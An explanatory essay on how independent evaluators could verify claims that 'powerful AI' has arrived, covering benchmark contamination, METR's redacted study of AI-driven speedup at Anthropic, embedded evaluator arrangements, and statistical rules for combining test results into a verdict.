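OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose the funding until December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. It admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

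None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But a promise not to train on the problems does not rule out other uses. For example, a developer could still use the problems to choose between two versions of a model, which would raise the final score somewhat.

Epoch AI withheld some solutions from OpenAI as a check. Suppose a developer has the answers to 250 problems but not to another 50, and its model solves 100 of the 250 (40%) and 14 of the 50 (28%). The 12-point gap could be luck, because its margin of error is about 14 points. A useful check needs more withheld solutions, perhaps as many as the developer has. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4 is easier to trust in this respect, because Epoch AI withheld some of those solutions too, and a system that misses about one problem in 43 must have solved nearly all of the problems with withheld solutions.

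A developer can also obtain private tasks during the test. If the model runs on the company's servers, every task passes through them, and the company could keep a copy. Evaluators can require the company to delete the tasks, but they can't easily verify that it has. They could instead run the model on their own machines, but they would need a copy of its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network, which companies guard closely. An easier precaution is to stop treating a task as private once any developer's servers have processed it.

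### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the deepest outside examination of an AI company so far, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

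METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup.

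This result shows that access to internal models can add evidence. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The result doesn't show that any model has the abilities of powerful AI, because a model can improve quickly and still be far from that goal.

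AEF-1 is a standard for work of this kind, covering an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, developed it with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. To meet the access part, SecureBio tests versions of a model that are as close as possible to what customers will get, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Under AEF-1's three headings, METR's assessment does well on the first two and poorly on the third:

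| Heading | For | Against | Rough score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment; METR could state its main conclusions freely | Free tokens; Anthropic invited METR, and two of its researchers helped with the data and analysis | Mostly met |
| Access | Scores of unreleased models, data on computing and staff, internal surveys, interviews | Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive; interviews avoided some topics | Mostly met |
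| Transparency | METR disclosed the redactions and described what they covered | Readers cannot see most of the key evidence | Partly met |

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

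In a response to the assessment that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The second reason is plausible, since a list of the most effective ways to use AI in research would help any competitor. But both reasons apply to much of the same material, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a particular passage for safety or for profit.

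Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers of a public version can miss. In that version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of 2, the level its safety policy treats as a warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

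The central estimate was 1.97, so "less than 2" was accurate, but it was misleading because it hid how close the estimate was to 2. Only someone with access to the private version could have noticed.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that forecasts for future models are among the things METR saw but couldn't describe. Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the company's conclusion.

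On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so Anthropic had apparently not yet published the analysis.

Some of the evidence that did become public is hard to use. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The pace of overall progress had only about doubled. Both figures could be right, because making engineers faster raises that pace by much less, as Greenblatt also expected. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and METR itself found these reports difficult to interpret.

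### Better knowledge that fewer people can check

A company will usually show its secrets only to people who agree not to publish them. The more an evaluator's conclusion depends on those secrets, the less of the reasoning outsiders can follow. More access therefore tends to make the conclusion both more accurate and harder to check.

Whether outsiders gain from this trade depends on how far they can trust the evaluator. Suppose a test based only on public evidence reaches the right verdict 75% of the time. An evaluator with full access is right 95% of the time if the team is competent and unbiased, and no better than a coin toss if it isn't. If $q$ is the chance that the team is competent and unbiased, its verdict is right with probability

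$$0.95q + 0.5(1 - q) = 0.5 + 0.45q$$

This exceeds 75% only if $q$ is above about 0.56. With $q = 0.9$, the verdict is right about 90% of the time, so the secret evidence is a clear improvement. With $q = 0.5$, the verdict is right less than 73% of the time, and outsiders would do better to rely on the public test.

An evaluator's record is then the main evidence about $q$. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about the use of Anthropic's models was poorly framed and had too small a sample. A team that wanted only to please its host would not have published that. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to come back, which gives it some reason to avoid a serious dispute.

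To give outsiders more than one evaluator's judgment without showing them the confidential evidence, a second team could study the same evidence and write its conclusions before reading the first team's. If both teams arrive at about 1.9, the result is less likely to come from one team's bias or carelessness. The evaluators could also publish a *hash* of the full report, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. When Anthropic later releases the report, perhaps after two years, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. thezvi instead suggests that Congress demand the full report.

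This problem should be smaller for a test of whether powerful AI has arrived than it was for METR's study. Evaluators can't explain why research has sped up without examining how the company trains its models. But to find out whether a system can keep books or run a pipetting robot, they need only the system and a record of what it did. They can publish that record and the result without revealing how the company trained the system.

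Evaluators would still need inside access for two parts of such a test. They would have to search the training data for leaked tasks and find out whether the company has a stronger model that it hasn't released. They cannot publish the private tasks before the test, but they can publish a hash of them beforehand and the tasks themselves after the verdict.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI promised to match this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The terms are better for readers than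 those of the eleven-week study, which began earlier and was a separate project:

| Arrangement | Outside staff | What the company may remove | What evaluators may disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July to August 2026 | One each from METR and Redwood Research | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | Nothing on their own authority |
| METR's study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About two and a half full-time | Any non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
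| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six | Only narrowly defined kinds of information | Their nature, and whether METR thinks they are justified |

OpenAI's pilot took place before the company made its promise. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and expected greater transparency in future.

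Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. The approval requirement is in tension with SecureBio's practice of publishing some reports independently of developers. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

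Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His firm sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his objection. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each produced one page of logs a day, each of the six METR employees would have 5,000 pages to read daily, so they would have to rely on samples and on software that picks out suspicious cases.

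The comparison is also weak because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, while Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. METR's own data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so even if every candidate team is honest, a company could influence the result by inviting one known to prefer the method with the lower figure.

### The panel that was to confirm AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have outsiders confirm that AGI had arrived, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on it. Willison traces how they tried to settle the question. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, AGI meant systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check such a test, but it measures profit instead of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular system that can't do most jobs,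 or earn less from one that can do them all.

The October 2025 agreement replaced the profit test with the panel of independent experts. It also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025), so Microsoft would lose much less than before if AGI were declared. It could still lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

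*OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* explains why the companies needed a referee. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down. Their opposed interests were the best feature of the arrangement, because each would have objected to a panel that favored the other.

But the announcement didn't explain who would choose the panel's members or what test they would apply. TechRadar notes that the announcement only stated, in one sentence, that a panel would verify the declaration. Unlike the profit test, which was a clear rule about the wrong quantity, the panel could have considered the right question, but it had no published rule for answering it.

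After the April 2026 amendment, the two companies no longer needed a panel to decide when the remaining payments would end, so nobody had to confirm Brockman's September declaration.

### Gains from saying yes and from saying no

A company that announces powerful AI can attract customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic could also claim that its forecast to the government was right. A company can also benefit from denying that powerful AI has arrived, because this postpones any stricter safeguards it has promised for more capable models and weakens the case for new regulation.

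A company can sometimes benefit from a claim of AGI without being bound by it. Brockman declared AGI only as his personal view, so OpenAI got the headlines without making a formal statement that a customer or a court could hold it to.

Warnings that powerful AI is close can also help a company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic described a delay to its next model as a business risk in its October filing and as a safety measure in Amodei's essay of 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence that investors liked the warning, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The article also complains that nobody outside the company can confirm the delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates.

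Someone other than the company should decide whether its "powerful AI" has arrived. A statement that hurts the speaker is normally more believable than one that helps, but this rule is of limited use here because outsiders often can't tell whether the company would gain more by saying yes or by saying no.

### Who could give the verdict

A *nonprofit* such as METR has the technical skill and can refuse payment. But it needs the company's invitation, and it may be too small. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers even though the organization has raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR also specializes in software and catastrophic risks, so it would need partners to judge a literary essay or a plate of pipetted samples.

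A *government institute* could have legal power to demand access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed draft European rules that would let official evaluators inspect model weights and the computers that run them, with every level of access the company's own employees have. These rules address serious risks, so a regulator might not be allowed to use them to test whether a system can do office work. Governments also have a stake in the result if they see AI as a national contest. Nine countries and the European Union already cooperate on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators crucial to trust in advanced AI.

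A *licensed auditor* would work like the firms that check company accounts. The risk of losing its license for careless work would give it a reason to be strict, but the company being tested would usually pay its fees. Tech Policy Press warns that many organizations that assess AI are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. An auditor is also better at confirming facts, such as which model version the evaluators tested, than at judging whether a research proposal deserves a Nobel Prize.

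An *expert panel* can make that kind of judgment, because it can include a chemist, an accountant and a laboratory technician. It can't run thousands of tests itself, and its verdict won't be independent unless its members are chosen independently.

The best arrangement would divide the work. A government institute would secure access to the company's strongest system, including an unreleased one if the law allows it. Nonprofits and specialists would write and run the tasks, and an auditor would confirm that every result came from the same system. A panel would then judge the results by a rule published before the tests. The company could nominate one panel member and a skeptical organization another, and those two would choose the rest together, as in commercial arbitration.

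A common fund could pay for the test. Human baselines and grading for the long tasks and the joint jobs would cost about $2.8 million, not including computing and task writing. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists six companies that signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $470,000. The fund could draw evaluators by lot from a list of qualified teams, so no company would choose or directly pay its own evaluators.

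## Deciding whether the whole package is present

A panel that has results for every component still needs a rule for combining them into one verdict. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 for expert knowledge, 95 for computer use and 20 for long tasks. It would be an excellent consultant for an afternoon, but it would fail at four out of five two-week jobs. Its combined score depends heavily on the rule:

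| Rule | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (95 + 95 + 20) / 3 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 95 × 95 × 20 | 56.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/95 + 1/95 + 1/20) | 42 |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 20 |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained in a strong component makes up for a point lost in a weak one. The geometric mean favors balanced scores, so doubling the long-task score to 40 would raise the geometric mean from 56.5 to about 71, while a perfect computer-use score would add only one point. With the minimum, only the long-task score matters until it is no longer the lowest.

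### Averaging ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic mean of an AI's scores in ten areas of mental ability, so each area counts for 10% of the total. The areas are based on a leading theory of human intelligence. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in them. The scores of two models, both now old, show how the method works. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4.

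An average is easy to understand and shows gradual progress. It is also fairly stable, because a mistake in one of the ten areas can move the total by at most 10 points. Its main weakness is that it can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage at all, and so have a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

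This weakness doesn't affect the paper's definition of AGI, which requires a score of 100%. An average can reach 100% only if every area does, so the definition requires every component. The averaging matters only for systems that score lower. A company that announced AGI at 90% would be using a much weaker rule.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths make up for severe gaps, and proposes a score that penalizes the gaps. All four rules in the table belong to one family. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

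$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages $M_p$ over $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives about 56 for scores of 95, 95 and 20. With this method, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% (Fourati's 58% is one point above the published figure).

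The principle is sound, but GPT-5's score depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001%, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, yet no test of realistic size could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions. This is weak support, because a puzzle score and a combined score for ten abilities need not be on the same scale.

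Fourati considers the minimum too strict to be practical because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. That is a good reason not to use it to track progress from year to year, but a much weaker objection to using it for a verdict, which should change only when the missing ability appears.

A test can also combine an average with minimums. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten scores in a weighted geometric mean but also sets thresholds that a system must meet to reach each level. The average shows overall progress, and the thresholds keep a system with a serious gap from advancing.

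### Passing every test

The forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to pass all four tests in its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*: a conversation in which the system has to pass for human, a set of language puzzles, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and an old Atari game.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces a harder Metaculus question that also has four tests. The system must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a detailed model car with a robot, answer questions in many fields, and write programs. In the question-answering test, it needs at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average, so a system that scored 100%, 100% and 70% in three subjects would fail despite averaging 90%.

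Forecasters need a rule like this because they have to agree later on who was right, and it leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "human-level". But passing four tests doesn't show that a system could pass a fifth, and a developer could prepare specifically for those four. Metaculus reduces this risk by requiring a unified system, one that could, for example, describe its progress while building the car.

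The harder question is also less strict than it appears, because a single demonstration is enough for the conversation and the model car. If a robot assembles the car in only 20% of attempts, a developer who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A "confident credible statement" by the developer can also settle the question, so a company might not have to demonstrate anything to outsiders.

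### Passing most tests

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

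Allowing two failures is sensible when the list of tasks is somewhat arbitrary. It keeps one badly designed task from deciding the bet, and few people would say a system isn't general just because it can't write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. But Marcus and Brundage put four of the tasks at the limits of the most proficient humans, so a system that passes must still do at least two of those four. The allowance therefore only partly answers the complaint in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

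The same allowance makes the rule unsuitable for testing Anthropic's claim. Anthropic named biology and computer science as examples of what it expected, but a system could win the bet for Brundage without being able to make scientific discoveries or write reliable long programs.

The bet also counts what would be feasible, even if nobody has built it. The judges may accept a task that would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Todd, by contrast, argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that AGI isn't here yet if a model needs additional software to become a capable agent and nobody has built it. Anthropic expected powerful AI systems to "emerge", so evaluators should follow Todd and test only what exists.

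DeepMind's levels also depend on "most" tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how general it is. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and the next level the 99th. A system at the top level outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach a level's percentile across most tasks, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains.

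Levels are more informative than a yes or no because they distinguish a system that matches an average accountant from one that beats nearly all accountants. But a single level can hide a weakness. Suppose a system scores at the 95th, 95th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults on three equally important groups of tasks. It would count as "Expert" because it is above the 90th percentile on most tasks, even though 80% of skilled adults do better on the third group. Lassiter and Bent report a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the levels classify systems only as "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, the highest of which requires the entire range of human mental tasks.

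The comparison group matters as much as the word "most". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most mental tasks, and equates this with DeepMind's "Competent" level. But the median adult can't do a tax audit, so a system could match that person and still be far worse than the median auditor.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that a system be compared with people on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social understanding. They don't combine the results into one score. They distinguish systems that fall below the human median on at least one faculty, systems above it on all ten, and systems at the 99th percentile on all ten. They say that even the last result would need more scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

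Most people would fail a test that required above-median scores on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would pass. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% would pass. Requiring all ten can therefore be a poor way to define "human-level". This isn't a problem for testing Anthropic's claim, since Anthropic described a system with more abilities than any one person.

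### The rule that follows from Anthropic's wording

Anthropic listed the properties of powerful AI together and didn't say that one could replace another. The test should therefore use an *all-components rule*, which counts the package as present only if every component passes. Averages are useful for showing progress, but a high chemistry score could raise the average of a system that still can't do long tasks.

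Anthropic required Nobel-level intellect in "most" disciplines but the ability to use "all" interfaces. Evaluators should therefore let a system fall short in a few disciplines but, if they read "all" strictly, require it to use every kind of interface. An inability to follow a phone call would then disqualify a system, even though very poor legal ability might not.

### Why the rule needs no correction for multiple tests

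Running more tests normally makes a system more likely to pass at least one by luck. If a system lacks all ten abilities being tested and has a 2.5% chance of passing each test anyway, it has about a 22% chance of passing at least one, assuming the tests are independent. Statisticians usually correct for this by making each test stricter.

The all-components rule doesn't need the correction. If a system lacks component $j$, it can get a false "present" for the package only by passing the test for $j$ by luck, so

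$$P(\text{passes every test}) \;\le\; P(\text{passes the test for } j) \;\le\; 2.5\%$$

Adding more tests can only lower the chance of a false "present", because the system would have to pass those too. This holds even if the tests aren't independent. The argument doesn't account for other errors, such as leaked answers, which could raise the chance of passing the test for $j$ far above 2.5%.

The price is that the rule misses many systems that do have the package. Suppose a system has three components, and each test has a 90% chance of detecting its component. If the tests are independent, the chance of detecting all three is

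$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

If a system has all ten components of a package and each test independently detects its component 90% of the time, evaluators will detect all ten only 35% of the time. To detect three components together 90% of the time, they need tests that each detect their component about 96.5% of the time. The extra testing is manageable. If the threshold is an 80% success rate and the system's true rate is 90%, a test needs about 137 tasks to detect the ability 90% of the time and about 177 to detect it 96.5% of the time.

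A rule that requires passing only some of the tests needs a correction for lucky passes. Suppose a system must pass 9 of 12 disciplines but has mastered only 8. It needs one lucky pass among the other four. If each of those tests has up to a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one can be as high as $1 - 0.975^4 \approx 10\%$.

One failed component is enough to declare the package absent. With eight kinds of interface, a system that is just good enough at all of them could have up to an 18% chance of a false failure on at least one. Evaluators should therefore repeat a failed test with new tasks before they declare the package absent.

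### Present, absent or undecided

A test that can only pass or fail a system treats weak evidence as if it were strong. If a system solves 19 of 20 tasks and the threshold is 80%, it looks good enough, but 20 tasks can't exclude a true rate of 77%. Evaluators should therefore choose a threshold before the test and use three verdicts:

- *Present:* the whole 95% confidence interval is above the threshold.
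- *Absent:* the whole interval is below the threshold.
- *Undecided:* the threshold lies inside the interval.

The package is present if every component is present and absent if any component is absent. Otherwise, it is undecided. A component that nobody has tested is undecided.

If evaluators chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could produce almost any verdict. For a system with an interval from 76% to 99%, a threshold of 75% gives "present" and a threshold of 80% gives "undecided". Both are reasonable standards, so readers couldn't tell whether the evaluators had picked one for the verdict it gave.

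The *Wilson interval* is a good choice for this purpose because, unlike the usual formula, it remains useful when a system succeeds almost every time. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

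### An invented test

The following results are invented. Evaluators test one system on three components:

- *Disciplines:* They choose 12 disciplines and require the system to match leading specialists in at least 9, as their reading of "most". Each discipline has its own exam and threshold.
- *Interfaces:* They test eight kinds of interface with 20 tasks each: text, audio, video, desktop programs, phone programs, the browser, live conversation and remote equipment. The system needs a success rate of 80% on every kind. Remote equipment covers Anthropic's requirement that the system can control laboratory machines.
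- *Long tasks:* They give the system 60 two-week jobs, which it may finish with clarification but without rescue. They set the threshold at 50% because experienced professionals had finished about half of similar jobs in an earlier trial.

| Part of the test | Result | 95% Wilson interval | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | 10 of 12 passed | None | 9 of 12 | Present |
| Text, desktop programs, browser | 20 of 20 each | 84% to 100% | 80% | Present |
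| Audio, video, phone programs, remote equipment | 19 of 20 each | 76% to 99% | 80% | Undecided |
| Live conversation | 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% | 80% | Absent |
| Long tasks | 38 of 60 | 51% to 74% | 50% | Present |

The score of 10 out of 12 has no interval because the 12 disciplines are the evaluators' whole list, not a sample. Each exam's result already includes an allowance for sampling error. If the evaluators had drawn the 12 at random from a much longer list, the interval would run from 55% to 95%. They could then say that the system had mastered more than half of the longer list, but not that it had mastered three quarters.

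Under the all-components rule, the package is absent because the system can't handle live conversation well enough. Other rules give different verdicts. For the rules based on raw scores, suppose the evaluators set a pass mark of 70%, and give the system 83% for disciplines, 92% for interfaces and 63% for long tasks:

| Rule | Result | Verdict on the package |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of at least 70% | 79.5% | Present |
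| Geometric mean of at least 70% | 78.6% | Present |
| Lowest component score of at least 70% | 63%, for long tasks | Undecided |
| Most components present | 2 of 3 | Present |
| At least 80% of the 21 separate tests passed | 14 present, 4 undecided, 3 absent | Undecided |
| Every component present | Interfaces absent | Absent |

Both means hide the problem, because strong results on the other seven interfaces bring the average for interfaces up to 92%. The lowest component score is also misleading. It belongs to long tasks, a component the system passed, since professionals finish only about half of such jobs. Raw scores for two weeks of work and a phone call aren't comparable, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Evaluators should compare each score with its own threshold before combining the verdicts.

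Another weakness of the rule that counts separate tests is that it weights each area by its number of tests. The disciplines supply 12 of the 21 tests and the long tasks only one, so a system could fail every long task and still pass 20 of 21. Evaluators could also change the verdict by splitting biology into botany, zoology and genetics, without learning anything new about the system.

The verdict also depends on how evaluators read "all interfaces". If they had decided in advance to allow one kind of interface to fail, the system would need seven passes. It has three, and four other kinds are undecided, so the verdict on the package would be undecided too. As with the claim's other ambiguous phrases, evaluators should report the verdict under each reading.

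### What a larger sample would change

Twenty tasks of each kind were too few for this test. With a threshold of 80%, a kind counts as "present" only if the system succeeds on all 20 tasks. A system with a true success rate of 95% would do that 36% of the time for any one kind, so its chance of passing all eight kinds is about 0.03%.

With 100 tasks of each kind, 88 successes are enough to pass. The same excellent system would then pass all eight kinds about 99% of the time. The number of interface tasks would rise from 160 to 800, a reasonable increase to make the verdict "present" attainable.

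The extra tasks would probably settle the four undecided kinds. If the system kept succeeding on 95% of tasks, its interval on 100 tasks would run from 89% to 98%, well above the threshold. Even 38 successes in 40 tasks would be enough, because the lower end of the interval would be 83%.

Live conversation would probably still fail, since 55 successes out of 100 would give an interval of 45% to 64%. But the original 20 calls aren't conclusive. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80% would succeed on 11 or fewer of 20 calls about 1% of the time. With eight kinds at that level, the chance of at least one result that bad is about 8%. Evaluators should therefore make 100 new calls before they announce that the package is absent.

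The long-task result could easily change in the other direction. One more failure (37 out of 60) would lower the bottom of the interval to 49% and change the verdict to "undecided". Testing twice as many jobs at the same success rate would give an interval from 54% to 71%, leaving a little more room above the threshold.

The 50% threshold is uncertain too. If professionals finished 30 of 60 jobs in the earlier trial, the system's lead is 13 points with a margin of error of about 18, so the system might be 4 points worse than the professionals. The result supports the claim that it is about as good as they are, but doesn't show that it is better.

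Evaluators have to plan any extra tasks before they see the results, because a second attempt gives a component another chance to pass by luck. For a component just below the threshold, the chance of being wrongly judged present rises from about 2.5% to nearly 5%. Evaluators can compensate by using 97.5% intervals for both attempts. Under that standard, even 20 out of 20 isn't quite enough, because the lower end of the interval falls to 79.9%. Starting with 100 tasks is simpler.

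### When to retest

A component with an undecided result needs testing on more tasks immediately, while the same version of the system is still available. A system that clearly failed doesn't need retesting until the company changes the model or the harness.

When a new version comes out, evaluators should start with the component the old version failed. In the invented example, they could give the new version 100 calls before running any two-week jobs. If it succeeds on only 60, the package is still absent and they can stop. If it passes, they also need to repeat all the other tests, because a new version can lose abilities the old one had.

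METR's time horizons can help evaluators decide when another long-task test is worth running. With the slope of 0.84 from the Claude Mythos Preview example, each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

Suppose the best system finishes 35% of the two-week jobs. Reaching the 50% threshold would take a little more than one doubling of the time horizon. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, the newest system might get there in three to five months. But a 60-job test gives "present" only if the system finishes at least 38 jobs, or 63%, which would take about two doublings, or six to nine months. A retest after three months would probably produce another "undecided".

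This calculation assumes that the trend continues and applies to these jobs, so evaluators should use it only for planning. They should test earlier if a company announces that powerful AI has arrived or releases a model that looks unusually capable.

Testers who reach a "present" verdict should record the version, the harness and the date of the test. The verdict remains true of that system on that date, but the company may later replace the system with a cheaper version that lacks the whole package.

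### The harm of each mistake

Tests can overestimate or underestimate intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious signals. It also notes that a capable test taker can look stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar.

Wrongly concluding that the whole package is present could lead a hospital to hand its billing to a system that can't do the job, or investors to pay for abilities that don't exist. It would also give Anthropic credit for a forecast that hadn't come true. If the public found out, they might take the next announcement less seriously, even if it were correct.

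A false "absent" could leave a government unprepared for a system that can already do most remote office work. The company might also keep using safeguards designed for weaker models. The all-components rule makes a false "absent" more likely, because one unlucky result is enough to fail a system that has every ability.

The balance depends on what someone plans to do with the verdict. Let $q$ be the probability that the package is present, $C_P$ the cost of acting when it is absent, and $C_A$ the cost of failing to act when it is present. Acting is worthwhile if

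$$q > \frac{C_P}{C_P + C_A}$$

Suppose a government could spend $10 million on preparations that would avoid $190 million in damage if the package is present. Then $C_P$ is $10 million and $C_A$, the net saving, is $180 million, so the government should act if $q$ is above about 5%. A company that would lose $900,000 by replacing its accountants too early, and only $100,000 by waiting too long, should be at least 90% sure before replacing them. If the verdict is still "undecided", the government should therefore prepare and the company should wait. Both would have to estimate $q$ from the test and whatever else they know, because a confidence interval doesn't supply it directly.

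*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should base policy on specific dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology, rather than wait for a general threshold, because a system can threaten national security even if it can't fold clothes. This is a strong argument against using the package as a trigger for safety rules. The system in the invented test fails on phone calls, but it would still be dangerous if it could help someone design a virus.

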